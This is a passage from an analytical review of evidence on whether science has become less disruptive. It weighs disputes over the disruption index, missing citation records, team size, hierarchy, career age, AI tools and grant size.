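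Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because Web of Science is not openly available. Holst told The Economist that his group had reconstructed how the 2023 study used the database and that the critique holds. Funk replied that they had done the reconstruction improperly. Curry and Waltman (2026) argue in *Disruption eruption* that the dispute shows why research about science needs to be more open.

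### One regression, two conclusions

Much of the argument concerns one model, the 2023 regression with a marker that Holst and colleagues added for records with zero references. They plotted the model's predictions and concluded that the decline in papers' disruptiveness was gone. Park and colleagues ran the same model on the original Web of Science data and found that D was 0.082 lower in 2010 than in 1945. They describe this as about the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also point out that Holst and colleagues' tables contain significant declines that the critique never discusses.

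The two groups compare the remaining decline with different things. In the two fields shown earlier, average D originally fell by 0.36 and 0.48, and a fall of 0.082 is about a fifth of that. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figures are simple averages and 0.082 comes from an adjusted model, but it suggests that most of the reported decline disappears and some remains. Both sides can therefore cite the same result as support.

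Statistical significance doesn't help much in judging whether the decline is large. Because the sample is so large, the model's estimates for individual years have standard errors of about 0.0017. A fall of 0.004 would also have been significant, though too small to attract attention.

The comparison with Nobel winners makes the remaining decline sound more dramatic than it is. If 4.3% of papers score exactly 1, they add 0.043 to the average. The overall average is 0.040, so the other 95.7% must average slightly below zero, assuming that both figures describe the same sample. The average used in the comparison therefore comes mostly from the disputed records. A typical paper scores very close to zero, and a fall of 0.082 doesn't mean that typical papers in 1945 were like Nobel-winning ones.

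Unlike the simple averages, the regression also estimates how D would have changed if the length of reference lists, the number of new papers in the field and the average number of authors had stayed the same. All three grew over the period, and once their contribution to D is separated out, the year estimates can fall even if the simple average is nearly flat. This may be why Holst and colleagues saw almost no decline in the averages while Park and colleagues found one in the regression.

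Park and colleagues offer other evidence that a decline remains. Using SciSciNet's precomputed scores, which leave out zero-reference records, they found that the average paper fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Four other measures, including DI5 and the version of D without N_R, also fell in both databases. This is better evidence than the 0.082 figure because it doesn't depend on the marker or the model and holds across measures with different weaknesses. But percentiles magnify small changes here, as they do for team size.

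They also tried to answer the point about random networks, using the version of D without N_R. This score fell in the real network and stayed flat in the rewired ones. But in a random network, later papers almost never cite both a paper and one of its references, so nearly every citing paper counts toward N_F and the score is close to 1 in every year. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the fall came from longer reference lists.

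Most likely, the steep fall in the 2023 charts was mostly an artefact of missing references, and a smaller decline in D remains. Part of that decline could also be an artefact, because the marker identifies records with no references at all but would miss a paper with twenty references of which the database recorded two. The regression for papers adjusts for references that the database couldn't link, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it. The effect of such partial gaps is known for patents.

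### Patents with half a history

Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, accept D as a measure and dispute only the data in the 2023 study that reported a decline. That study ignored every citation to a patent granted before 1976, the first year with machine-readable records. A patent from 1980 could therefore appear to cite only about four years of earlier patents, while one from 2010 could appear to cite more than thirty.

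For example, a patent from 1980 cites 13 earlier patents, all published between 1958 and 1974, but the 2023 data include none of these citations. A patent from 2003 cites 11, published between 1987 and 2001, and the data include all of them. In an earlier working paper, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), Macher and his co-authors calculated that 38% of patents from 1980 appeared to have no references after the cut-off, compared with less than 2% when the records were complete.

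They then recalculated D for about 3.7 million patents with the older citations restored. Average D in 1980 dropped from 0.39 to 0.09, while the average in 2010 stayed at 0.05. The decline between those years shrank from 0.34 to 0.04, so the missing citations accounted for 88% of the original decline.

The most convincing part of the paper is a simple experiment in which Macher and colleagues moved the cut-off to 1986 and then to 1996. Each time, average D started high just after the new cut-off and then dropped steeply toward the corrected line. The date of a real slowdown in invention wouldn't depend on which old citations an analyst deleted.

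These results also cast doubt on the reply's figure for patents. Using the original patent data and the marker for zero-reference records, Park and colleagues found a remaining decline of 0.155 between 1980 and 2010, almost four times the decline that Macher and colleagues found with the citations restored. The marker doesn't flag a 1980 patent that cites ten patents from the 1960s and one from 1978, because that patent still has one reference on record.

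A change in US law has allowed patents to cite published applications as well as granted patents since late 2000, and by 2015 applications received a quarter of all citations. Leaving out citations to applications creates the opposite problem, making recent patents look more disruptive than they are. With both corrections, average D declined slightly until 2005 and has been stable since.

Macher and colleagues also found that the number of patents scoring above 0.75 more than doubled between 1980 and 2016. The working paper reports that this number rose nearly twentyfold in information technology and didn't grow among mechanical patents. But the total number of patents also rose, from an average of about 118,000 a year between 1980 and 2010 to about 277,000 a year between 2011 and 2016. The count therefore doesn't show that a patent is more likely to be highly disruptive than it used to be.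 Macher and colleagues call the fall from 0.09 to 0.05 marginal, but it is a drop of more than 40%.

### Citation inflation and the trend since 1995

Even with perfect records, citation inflation would push D toward zero as reference lists grow. Park, Leahey and Funk tried to correct for this in 2023 by subtracting the number of references in a paper's list from N_R. Petersen and colleagues show that this correction does very little. If the paper in the worked example with the famous reference had 15 references, the correction would lower N_R from 520 to 505, and D would hardly change.

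Petersen and his co-authors also estimated how D changed over time in the articles they had used to study team size, a sample with no zero-reference records. After adjusting for reference count, citations and team size, they found no meaningful decline between 1995 and 2015. D rose slightly after 2008, to 0.06 standard deviations above its 1995 level, but they regard this rise as noise.

This is good evidence that D has not been falling recently, but it doesn't cover the decades when most of the reported decline took place. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Park, Leahey and Funk, make this objection in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* They add that Petersen's restrictions, which also excluded papers with more than 1,000 citations, may have removed some of the most disruptive work. The year estimates in the 2025 reply support the point about timing. D had fallen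 by 0.051 of the eventual 0.082 by 1980, and it fell by only about 0.018 between 1995 and 2010.

The two sides disagree less about recent decades than the headlines suggest. Most of the uncertainty is about 1945 to 1980, the period with the poorest records.

### Evidence that does not rely on D

The most influential evidence from outside citation research comes from a 2020 economics study by Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. They studied research productivity, meaning how much technological progress or economic growth a given amount of research effort produces. Macher and colleagues quote the study's estimate that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. According to The Economist's summary of the findings, technological progress in many industries has become steadily more expensive.

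Zero-reference records don't affect Bloom's result, but it concerns productivity, which is different from disruptiveness. An industry could need more researchers each year to achieve the same improvement whether those researchers displace old methods or refine them. The result fits well with the steady count of highly disruptive work, since constant output from a growing workforce means falling productivity, but it doesn't show that the character of research has changed.

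Johan Chu and James Evans, a co-author of the 2019 study, proposed in 2021 that the growth of scientific fields slows progress within them. They argued that new papers in a very large field compete with so many others for attention that citations keep going to works that are already famous. Their work is only partly independent support for the 2023 finding, although people sometimes present it as fully independent, because one of its main results also uses the disruption index. According to the inventory by Wu and colleagues, the share of disruptive papers dropped from about 49% to 13% as fields grew. Larger fields can also have longer reference lists and more complete records, so this comparison shares some of the weaknesses of the comparison over time.

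The inventory lists 105 studies with evidence on trends in disruptiveness, most of which report a decline. This count calls for caution because many of the studies calculate the same index, or a close variant, from the same few databases. A flaw in the index or the records would affect dozens of them at once. The inventory even includes the critique by Holst and colleagues, which it describes as finding a significant decline.

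The studies that don't use citations are more useful, although they measure quite different things:

- Bowen and colleagues analysed the text of US patents and found that average disruptive potential fell to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.
- Yang compared a citation measure with a text-based one on more than six million patents. The citation measure fell steadily, while the text-based one rose and fell with the economy.
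- Bessen found that a leading firm's chance of losing its position to a rival is less than half what it was in the late 1990s.
- Jeong and Lee scored about 12,600 mobile phones and similar products by the parts and software they shared, and found that each company's first product lines were the most disruptive.

Bessen's result concerns competition between firms, which can weaken for reasons unrelated to research. The phone study may have the same problem as the patents, because the first products in any dataset have few or no recorded predecessors and so have a good chance of looking disruptive. The inventory includes a study of US court cases in which average D fell from 0.807 to 0.003 between 1800 and 2000. It may have the same problem, since the earliest cases had few earlier American cases to cite.

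Some fields go against the overall decline in disruptiveness scores. Tang and colleagues found that the disruptiveness of AI research declined from 1950 to 2014, then rose sharply as deep learning took over. Others report rising scores in fetal surgery and in economics papers that use machine learning. Wu and colleagues argue that if the decline were a mechanical artefact, it wouldn't have exceptions like these. That would be true if the artefact affected every field equally, but reference lists and database coverage change at different rates in different fields. The AI result is plausible because the field's history independently shows that deep learning displaced many older methods.

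This evidence makes some slowdown likely, particularly in how much progress a given amount of research produces. It gives much weaker support to the claim that papers displace earlier work far less often than they did in 1945.

### Whether larger teams could explain a decline

Teams grew during the same decades that D fell, and the 2019 study found lower scores for larger teams. The growth of teams may therefore have made science less disruptive. A rough calculation shows how much of the decline it could explain.

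An average gain of four authors per paper between 1945 and 2010 is a high estimate, since papers with one or two authors still made up 31% of the total in the 2010s. Multiplying that gain by the available estimates of how much D falls with each added author gives the following total declines in D.

| Estimate | Fall in D per added author | Fall from four added authors | As a share of 0.082 |
|---|---|---|---|
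| Multiverse analysis, average | 0.00012 | 0.0005 | 0.6% |
| 2017 preprint, with author fixed effects | 0.00018 | 0.0007 | 0.9% |
| 2017 preprint, without them | 0.00027 | 0.0011 | 1.3% |

Even the largest estimate of the per-author effect accounts for little more than 1% of the decline that remains after the critics' correction. This calculation is inexact because the multiverse estimate comes from papers published between 2000 and 2005. Scores were clustered more tightly around zero then than in 1945, so adding an author may have made a bigger difference in earlier decades. But the effect would have to be dozens of times larger to explain most of the decline.

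The 2025 regression supports the same conclusion. The fall of 0.082 is what remains after adjusting for the average number of authors per paper in each field and year.

In the 2019 data, 8.6% of solo papers and 1.4% of ten-author papers were among the most disruptive 5%, which allows a similar calculation. Solo papers fell from 49% of all papers in the 1950s to 13% in the 2010s. If team size causes this entire gap in disruptiveness, and every paper with two or more authors does as badly as one with ten, that decline would reduce the share of all papers reaching the top group from 4.9% to 2.3%.

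That is a much bigger effect than the effect on the average, and it would matter if it were real. But the assumptions are extreme, because papers by two or three authors are surely more likely to be highly disruptive than papers by ten. Even this halving is much smaller than the change Park, Leahey and Funk described. If the number of highly disruptive papers stayed the same while the total grew about eightfold, their share fell to about an eighth. Larger teams could have contributed to such a fall, but something else would have to explain most of it.

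The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that team growth drove the decline. The share of papers with one or two authors fell by 14 percentage points between the 1950s and the 1970s, and by 21 points between the 1970s and the 1990s. D fell fastest in the earlier period, when teams were growing more slowly. Social scientists still work in smaller teams than natural scientists, yet average D fell more in the social sciences (0.48) than in the physical sciences (0.36). Missing references affect these averages, so the comparison between fields is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea either.

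A correlation between two trends over the same decades can't show that one caused the other, because almost anything that rises steadily will correlate with anything that falls steadily. Park and colleagues compared the 15.5-point fall in disruptiveness with several other changes since 1945, each measured in percentile points. Team size rose by 28.0, the share of women on teams by 13.6, the age of cited work by 13.2 and the number of countries per team by 7.1. All of these would correlate strongly with the fall in disruptiveness. The researchers included them only to give a sense of scale and state that they don't mean to suggest causes.

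The ageing of scientists is another possible explanation for the decline. The *Science* paper that Larrègue and Gingras criticise argued that scientists become less disruptive as their careers lengthen, and linked this to the end of mandatory retirement. Someone looking only at the trends could attribute the decline to older scientists as easily as to larger teams.

Both trends could also have a common cause. As a field accumulates knowledge, its researchers may have to specialise and therefore need more collaborators. They may also rely on more earlier work, which later authors continue to cite. Teams would then grow while D fell, and making teams smaller wouldn't restore the earlier scores.

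## Why team size might change the work

A funder who hopes to get more disruptive work from small teams needs to know why they might produce it. If the reason is that small teams lose less when a project fails, dividing a large group will help only if the funder tolerates failure. Dividing the group may not help at all if small teams are more disruptive because bold researchers prefer to work in them.

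### Failure and agreement

A failed project does much less harm to a team of two than to a team of twenty. The larger team has more salaries to pay and more members who need a publication, so it has good reason to choose questions that are sure to produce one. If this makes small teams bolder, their results should vary more, with more outright failures and more breakthroughs. The citation data fit this prediction, since solo papers are more likely to go uncited and also more likely to rank in the most disruptive 5%. But a solo paper can also go uncited for reasons unrelated to risk, such as appearing in an obscure journal.

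The 2019 finding that small government-funded teams were no more disruptive than large ones is also consistent with the idea that small teams can take more risks because they lose less when a project fails. They can't use that advantage if reviewers approve only safe proposals.

Small teams also have fewer people to persuade. Suppose each member independently has an 80% chance of accepting an unusual idea, and everyone must agree. A team of two would accept the idea 64% of the time, a team of five 33% and a team of ten 11%. In practice, colleagues influence each other, and in many teams one person decides. If large teams are cautious because everyone must agree, a large team with a single decision-maker should be bolder than one whose members share control.

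### Coordination and distance

A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other, so five people form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, treat this as a trade-off in which a team adds people to a task only while each newcomer contributes more than is lost to the extra coordination.

The formula gives an upper limit, because a team of fifty rarely needs every pair to talk. Five groups of ten, whose leaders also talk to each other, need only 235 links. Smaller teams divide their work too. Bianchini and Coroama studied *PLOS ONE*, a journal that requires authors to state who did what. In 2018–19, its multi-author papers had 6.6 authors on average, of whom 4.1 helped with ideas and methods and 2.5 with data and code.

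Large teams are harder to coordinate, which should make them slow or expensive but not necessarily less disruptive. Explaining why they would be less disruptive also requires assuming that new ideas are harder to communicate than routine tasks, because people can't yet put them clearly into words. Researchers can test this by studying long-distance collaboration, since distance makes communication harder without adding people.

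*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) analysed 20.1 million papers from 1960 to 2020. The share with a D above zero was 28% when all authors worked in the same city and 22% when they were more than 600 km apart. With author fixed effects and controls for team size, field, period and several other factors, the gap was 0.9 percentage points (20.4% for on-site teams and 19.5% for remote teams). The listed controls do not include reference count, so even this small gap could partly reflect longer reference lists.

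Their evidence on who did what is more useful because it doesn't depend on D. They compared what 21,373 scientists did in on-site teams with what the same scientists did in remote teams.

| Task | Share taking part, on-site teams | Share taking part, remote teams |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

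Junior and senior researchers were also less likely to conceive research together when they worked remotely. In on-site teams, two co-authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, however much their citation counts differed. In remote teams, the chance fell from 33% for co-authors with equal citation counts to 23% for the most unequal pairs. This supports the claim that difficulty communicating hinders new ideas most. Another possible explanation is that researchers recruit distant colleagues for a particular job after the idea already exists.

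In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) came closer to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. They compared teams' papers from when the members worked in one place with those from after they spread out, and found a significant drop in disruptive work. But people don't move at random, and someone may leave partly because a joint project has run out of ideas.

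The result may also be out of date. According to VoxEU's *Disrupting science*, a column about the study, the effect reversed after 2010, probably because of better remote-work technology. But Lin, Frey and Wu found that remote teams were less disruptive in every period. Frey worked on both studies, which both scored papers by their disruptiveness. Papers from the late 2010s had only a few years of citations when the studies appeared, so neither study is a reliable guide to recent remote work.

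### What larger teams make possible

The best-known argument for larger teams is the "burden of knowledge", which the economist Benjamin Jones described in 2009. As scientific results accumulate, each newcomer has more to learn before contributing anything new. Researchers respond by training for longer, specialising more narrowly and working with people who have the knowledge they lack.

If Jones is right, teams should grow most in fields where one person can master the smallest share of the knowledge a project needs. Differences between fields are roughly consistent with this. Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, report that the average physics paper had 1.66 authors in 1960 and 7.95 in 2020, while the average in philosophy rose by only 13%. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* estimates that teams grew by 37% between 2010 and 2022 in the fields it covers. Individual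 papers remained focused on narrow topics, which suggests that each problem now takes more specialists. But large shared instruments and looser authorship rules would also lengthen author lists.

The burden of knowledge implies that small teams can't attempt some problems, or will attempt them without expertise they need, but not that large teams are more disruptive. Comparing finished papers can't reveal small teams' disadvantage, because it leaves out the projects they never started.

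Division of labour is a related advantage, since people can spend their time on what they do best. In practice, the division is far from complete. Bianchini and Coroama sorted research into six broad kinds of task and found that the average *PLOS ONE* author took part in 3.2 of them. Any two co-authors shared about half of their tasks. Division of labour should lead to better-executed papers and more of them, which could help explain why large teams get more citations, but it is unclear how it would affect whether those papers displace earlier work.

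Some research questions require a large team because only a large group can build and run the instrument needed to answer them. Like physicists, computer scientists and psychologists often work in large, grant-funded groups, but Matsui found that the annual trend in the share of solo papers in computer science and psychology rose by about 1.7 percentage points after 2022. The trend in physics didn't change, so the need for instruments seems to keep physicists in teams more than habit does.

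### Hierarchy within a team

As teams grow, they mostly add people in supporting roles. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, studied this with 89,575 statements of who did what on a paper. They separated leading roles, such as conceiving and writing, from supporting ones, such as collecting data. On average, about 40% of a paper's authors had a leading role.

Few papers have such statements, so the researchers trained a model to estimate the share for 16.4 million papers published between 1950 and 2015. Flatter teams, in which more people lead, were more likely to write a paper in the most novel 10%, and their papers scored as less developmental. These papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty years. The researchers report that these patterns held when they used author fixed effects and controlled for team size, career age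 and grants.

These results are evidence against the idea that large teams are cautious because their members need to agree, since a flat team has more people who must agree. They also suggest an alternative to making teams smaller, which is to give junior members leading roles, as Xu and colleagues propose.

Hierarchy is difficult to separate from size, however. Every team has at least one leader, so the share of leaders is at least 50% in a team of two but can be as low as 2% in a team of fifty. The model also used team size to estimate this share, and its estimates had a correlation of only 0.66 with the real values. Controlling for team size may therefore leave some of its influence in the results. Xu and colleagues measured novelty by how rarely a paper's topics appear together, so the novelty result is a better reason to take hierarchy seriously than the finding about development, which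 depends on D.

*Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021), which uses career age as a proxy for power, gives some support, as it also associates flatter teams with greater impact. The trend over time is less clear. Xu and colleagues estimate that the share of teams in which fewer than half the members lead rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015, but *Not Just Large* (2026), based on 150,817 papers with contribution statements, reports that teams are becoming flatter in every country it covers. Both could be true, because journals began to collect these statements only recently, so the second study covers a shorter period.

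### A synergy score based on team size

Zheng and Hou analysed 14.3 million papers and concluded that "collaborative synergy", rather than team size alone, accounts for 75–85% of the relationship between teams and disruption. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case a "synergy factor" meant to capture the benefits and drawbacks of working in a group of a given size.

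Zheng and Hou did not observe how well any team worked together. They assumed that scientists choose the team sizes that pay off, and inferred synergy from how common each size is. If *m*(*g*) is the number of papers with *g* authors in a field, the share of all author places that belong to papers of that size is

*p*(*g*) = *g* × *m*(*g*) / (sum of *x* × *m*(*x*) over every team size *x*)

Their equations for the synergy factor then reduce to

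*R*(*g*) = *g* × *p*(*g*) / (sum of *p*(*x*)² over every team size *x*)

In a field with equal numbers of papers by one, two and three authors, the values of *p* are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the synergy factors are 0.43, 1.71 and 3.86. The factor for teams of three is nine times that for solo authors, although the calculation uses no information about how anyone collaborated.

For the mediation analysis, Zheng and Hou replaced these values with a smooth curve for each field, which still depends only on team size. Two biology papers with five authors always get the same synergy value, however well each team worked together. The analysis therefore divides the effect of team size into a straight-line part and a curved part and attributes the curved part to synergy, so it can't show that something other than size matters. The outcome was DI5 with a five-year window, so the result also shares the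 weaknesses of citation-based scores.

In another part of the study, Zheng and Hou matched similar papers and found that those with an author in the top 10% of the field for past disruptiveness scored 0.0152 higher, while those with a highly cited author scored 0.0150 lower. These differences are more than a hundred times the average effect of adding one author in the multiverse analysis, although the two analyses use different versions of the index. But an author who habitually cites few sources will tend to get high scores on both old and new papers, so past scores could predict new ones even if the author has no special talent for disruption.

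### Academic age

In a 2026 *Science* paper on disruption and academic age, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans studied 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. Larrègue and Gingras write that the scientists' chance of writing a paper in the most disruptive 10% fell sharply with career age in every field. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, Evans thinks the causes are partly social, because well-known scholars face pressure to return to the work that made them famous.

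Baten (2025) reports that teams with more first-time authors produce more disruptive work across disciplines, periods and team sizes. Two teams of the same size could therefore produce quite different work, depending on their members' experience, and a large group with many newcomers might be more disruptive than a small group of veterans.

The small-team and ageing results both use disruption scores, and citing habits offer a simpler explanation for both. A veteran may cite decades of their own work, which later authors then cite again, while a first-time author has no earlier papers to cite. Average D was also falling for everyone during a 40-year career, so the effect of ageing is hard to separate from the general decline. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) retests both results with several related indices. It concludes that results based on the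 disruption index may mostly reflect something other than a capacity for foundational research. The link with age was more robust, since several of the paper's measures declined together as researchers got older.

Cui and his co-authors also used a natural experiment, the end of mandatory retirement for American academics in 1994. They compared the age of the works that American and British scientists cited before and after the change. This avoids relying on the disruption index, D, but citing older work isn't the same as being less disruptive. The effect was also small. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference reached about 0.3 years and was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. They add that references had been getting older for decades in both countries.

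### Selection into small teams

In all of these mechanisms, something about the team changes the work. The work could just as plausibly affect the size of the team, because an early-stage question may need only one or two people, while an established line of research can use many.

Small teams could produce more disruptive work because they choose bolder projects, even if team size itself has no effect. Suppose a bold project has a 10% chance of displacing earlier work and a routine one has a 1% chance, whatever the size of the team. If half of small-team projects are bold but only a tenth of large-team projects are, 5.5% of small-team projects will displace earlier work, compared with 1.9% of large-team projects. Small teams would look almost three times as disruptive, but splitting up the large teams would not make their work more disruptive unless the new teams also chose bolder projects.

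Comparing papers by the same author, as the 2019 study did, can't rule this out, but a randomized experiment could. A funder could approve a set of proposals, then randomly give each one money for either two researchers or eight. Because the funder would choose the projects before assigning team sizes, any later difference would come from the size of the team and the money that paid for it. Independent experts could judge the results without knowing the team sizes, so the experiment wouldn't have to rely on D.

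None of the large studies of team size assigned scientists to teams at random. Xu and colleagues cite experiments and other studies in which groups with more balanced communication were better at solving problems, but these concern how people work together rather than group size. An easier approach than random assignment is to look for events that change the need for collaborators without changing the questions researchers want to answer. Bianchini and Coroama cite a 2017 study by Florenta Teodoridis, who found that teams relied less on specialists when a research technology became cheaper. AI tools may be a much larger change of this kind.

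### AI tools and smaller teams

Teams that used AI were already smaller than other teams before chatbots became common. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that applied AI methods, mostly older forms of machine learning. These papers had on average 1.33 (19%) fewer authors than the others. Junior researchers accounted for most of the difference. AI papers averaged 1.99 researchers who had not yet led a project, compared with 2.89 on other papers, and 3.58 established researchers, compared with 4.01.

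Although their teams were smaller, AI papers as a group covered a range of topics 4.63% narrower than other papers did, and later papers that cited them engaged less with each other. Hao and colleagues found that AI research clusters in areas with plentiful data, which suggests that the type of work explains both the smaller teams and the narrower range of topics.

Teams also appear to have become slightly smaller since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In *PLOS ONE*, Bianchini and Coroama found that the average multi-author team shrank from 6.62 people in 2018–19 to 6.23 in 2024–25. Fewer members also took part in each task. After adjusting for team size, the share of a team that helped with ideas and methods was 2.6 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2022, or about a quarter of a person in a team of ten. The changes were concentrated in newly formed teams. Groups whose members had all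 published together before divided their work much as they had previously, and their average size grew from 4.19 to 4.85 people.

Two other studies suggest that help with writing is part of the reason. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) also covers *PLOS ONE*, and reports that teams shrank after 2022 on papers whose first authors were not native English speakers. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* associates signs of AI-assisted writing with smaller teams in 144,930 papers, although the evidence was weaker in *Nature* journals. But software that detects AI writing is unreliable. Bianchini and Coroama abandoned two detection methods, partly because they flagged papers published before AI writing tools existed.

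The evidence on whether AI makes teams smaller is mixed. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* cites a 2026 study by Hosseinioun and colleagues, who found that AI was shifting resources toward larger teams. Teams could shrink on ordinary papers if AI replaces some helpers, while ambitious projects expand.

Matsui's study of solo authors gives the best indication so far of what happens to the work when teams shrink. He compared researchers who published alone after 2022 with those who published with co-authors. The solo authors' papers covered a 23% narrower range of subjects and stayed just as close to the subjects of their earlier joint work. If working alone made researchers more adventurous, they should have moved further from those subjects. However, Matsui measured subject matter rather than disruptiveness, and a paper on a familiar subject can still overturn what people believed about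 it.

AI tools don't provide a clean test of the effect of team size, because they change the research as well as the number of people needed to do it. They also reached almost all researchers at once, which leaves no comparison group. Papers written with these tools are too recent for citation data to show whether the smaller teams are more disruptive.

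## From the size of a team to the size of a laboratory

Almost all the evidence on disruptiveness concerns the number of authors on a paper, which no funder decides. Funders decide how much money to give, how many people to give it to, and whether those people work for the same organisation. Most of the evidence about these choices measures output, citations or reliability instead of disruptiveness.

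### Four kinds of size

Arguments about "small" and "large" science conflate four quantities: the number of authors on a paper, the size of a research group, the size of a laboratory's staff, and the share of a field's money that one decision-maker controls. Any of these can be large while the others are small.

A laboratory with a thousand staff can publish three-author papers, and three authors can represent more than three employers. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) lists five organisations for its three authors.

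Group size and author count differ too. *Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) found that in UK biology the average group had 7.3 members, including its leader, while the average paper had 9.3 authors. Many of those authors must have come from outside the group. Even a huge project need not belong to one laboratory. According to *Big Biology*, large physics projects are centralised, while large biology projects tend to be networks.

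Directing a laboratory is different from controlling its money. If ten small laboratories all depend on one foundation, each has its own director, but the foundation can close any of them. Having many funders doesn't guarantee variety either. Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that Danish public and private funders together gave a very large share of their money to a small elite of researchers and a narrow set of topics. Madsen and Aagaard suggest that this could happen without anyone planning it because the funders had overlapping priorities, used similar criteria of excellence and didn't coordinate.

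Researchers often use one of these quantities as a proxy for another. In *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016) note that studies of research groups typically infer a group's membership from co-authorship. *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion* (2022) likewise treats the number of authors as the size of the group.

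### Members of a group

Cook and colleagues avoided this problem by asking group leaders how many people were in their groups. They wrote to 2,849 leaders in UK biology departments and used the replies of 398 who had been at the same institution for five years. The average leader had published 22 papers in that time.

Larger groups published more papers, but not in proportion to their size. The number of papers rose with group size to the power 0.57, so a group twice the size published about 48% more, compared with 100% more for two separate groups of the original size.

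The explanation was not that people in large groups got less done. When the researchers fitted a straight line to the data, they got

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader)

Each additional member was associated with about 1.9 more papers, regardless of the group's size. Large groups published less per person because they had only one leader, who accounts for the first 10.1 papers in the linear fit. A group of 15 would publish about 37 papers, while three groups of five would publish about 53 in total, entirely because they would have two more leaders and two fewer ordinary members. This is some evidence that the need to coordinate reduces output only modestly in groups of ordinary size.

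Leaders cost more than other group members, but Cook and colleagues calculate that funding more small groups still produces more papers for the money unless a student or postdoctoral researcher costs less than a fifth as much as a leader. They also warn that appointing more leaders would probably lower their average quality. The leaders in the sample were established scientists, and a new one might not add another ten papers.

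Group size was a poor predictor of quality. It explained only about 2% of the variation in how highly cited the groups' journals were, and citations per paper barely rose with group size. Bloch and colleagues, summarising earlier research, found no conclusive evidence of economies of scale. They put the critical mass of a group at around five to eight members, although Cook's straight line shows no sign of one.

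Results look different for whole institutions than for teams. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (2017) reviewed 51 papers on whether larger units are more productive for their size. The table covers most of the 42 papers that reached a single overall conclusion or none. The remaining papers in each row found constant returns, a peak at medium size, or no clear result.

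| Unit studied | Papers | Larger units more productive | Larger units less productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual group leader | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Research team | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Department | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| University or institute | 13 | 9 | 3 |

Evidence for economies of scale comes mostly from universities and institutes, while studies of teams show no clear pattern. Counting papers is a crude way to weigh evidence, and large universities may simply attract better researchers. But the difference between institutions and teams makes sense if separate groups benefit from sharing buildings and equipment. It suggests that a large institution made up of small groups could work well, which we can't see unless we distinguish team size from institution size.

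### Money per researcher

Average grants have grown in many countries. In China's largest basic-research programme they quadrupled between 2001 and 2020, according to *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* (2022). To find out whether larger grants buy more, Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university scientists who received federal research grants in 2002. They related each scientist's impact, *I*, to funding, *F*:

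*I* = *a* × *F*^*b*

If *b* is 1, a dollar buys the same impact in a large grant as in a small one. If *b* is below 1, many small grants produce more total impact, and if it is above 1, a few large ones do. The table gives their estimates of *b*, with an asterisk on those they couldn't statistically distinguish from 1.

| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
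| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84* | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76* | 1.14* | 0.73* |
| Citations to the most-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79* | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Fortin and Currie conclude that spreading money widely works better. Their evidence for this is weaker for total citations, because none of the three estimates differs reliably from 1. It is clearest for highly cited papers, which would matter most to a funder hoping for breakthroughs. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between scientists on any measure.

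Fortin and Currie also compared one scientist on a double grant with two on average grants. On average, the double-funded scientist's best paper got 14% fewer citations than the pair's best paper, although it should get 58% more than the best paper of one average-funded scientist. The pair did better because scientists with the same funding differ so much that the better of two has a large advantage. Fortin and Currie describe each grantee as an experiment, which means that a funder runs fewer experiments by making fewer grants.

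The usual case for concentrating funding is that a few scientists are far more productive than the rest and that past performance predicts future performance (*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, 2025). Fortin and Currie also found that past performance was predictive. But scientists whose grants increased did not publish more as a result, so being able to identify good scientists doesn't by itself justify giving them more money.

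Other studies of grant size mostly agree. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 19 of which compared grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of those, larger grants made no difference, did worse, or brought diminishing gains beyond some threshold. The other two found that larger grants did better but didn't look for a threshold.

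The thresholds vary widely. At one US health institute, performance seemed to fall once a laboratory had more than about $750,000 a year, while at another, returns diminished only for grants above about $4.5 million. Cook and colleagues point out that the first figure was reported without a statistical test. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, and that most countries have concentrated funding too much. Nearly half of the papers they reviewed cover medicine, and more than half concern the United States or Canada. They also left out studies of whole institutions, so the 17 out of 19 result applies to grants to people and groups and doesn't establish how large a laboratory should be.

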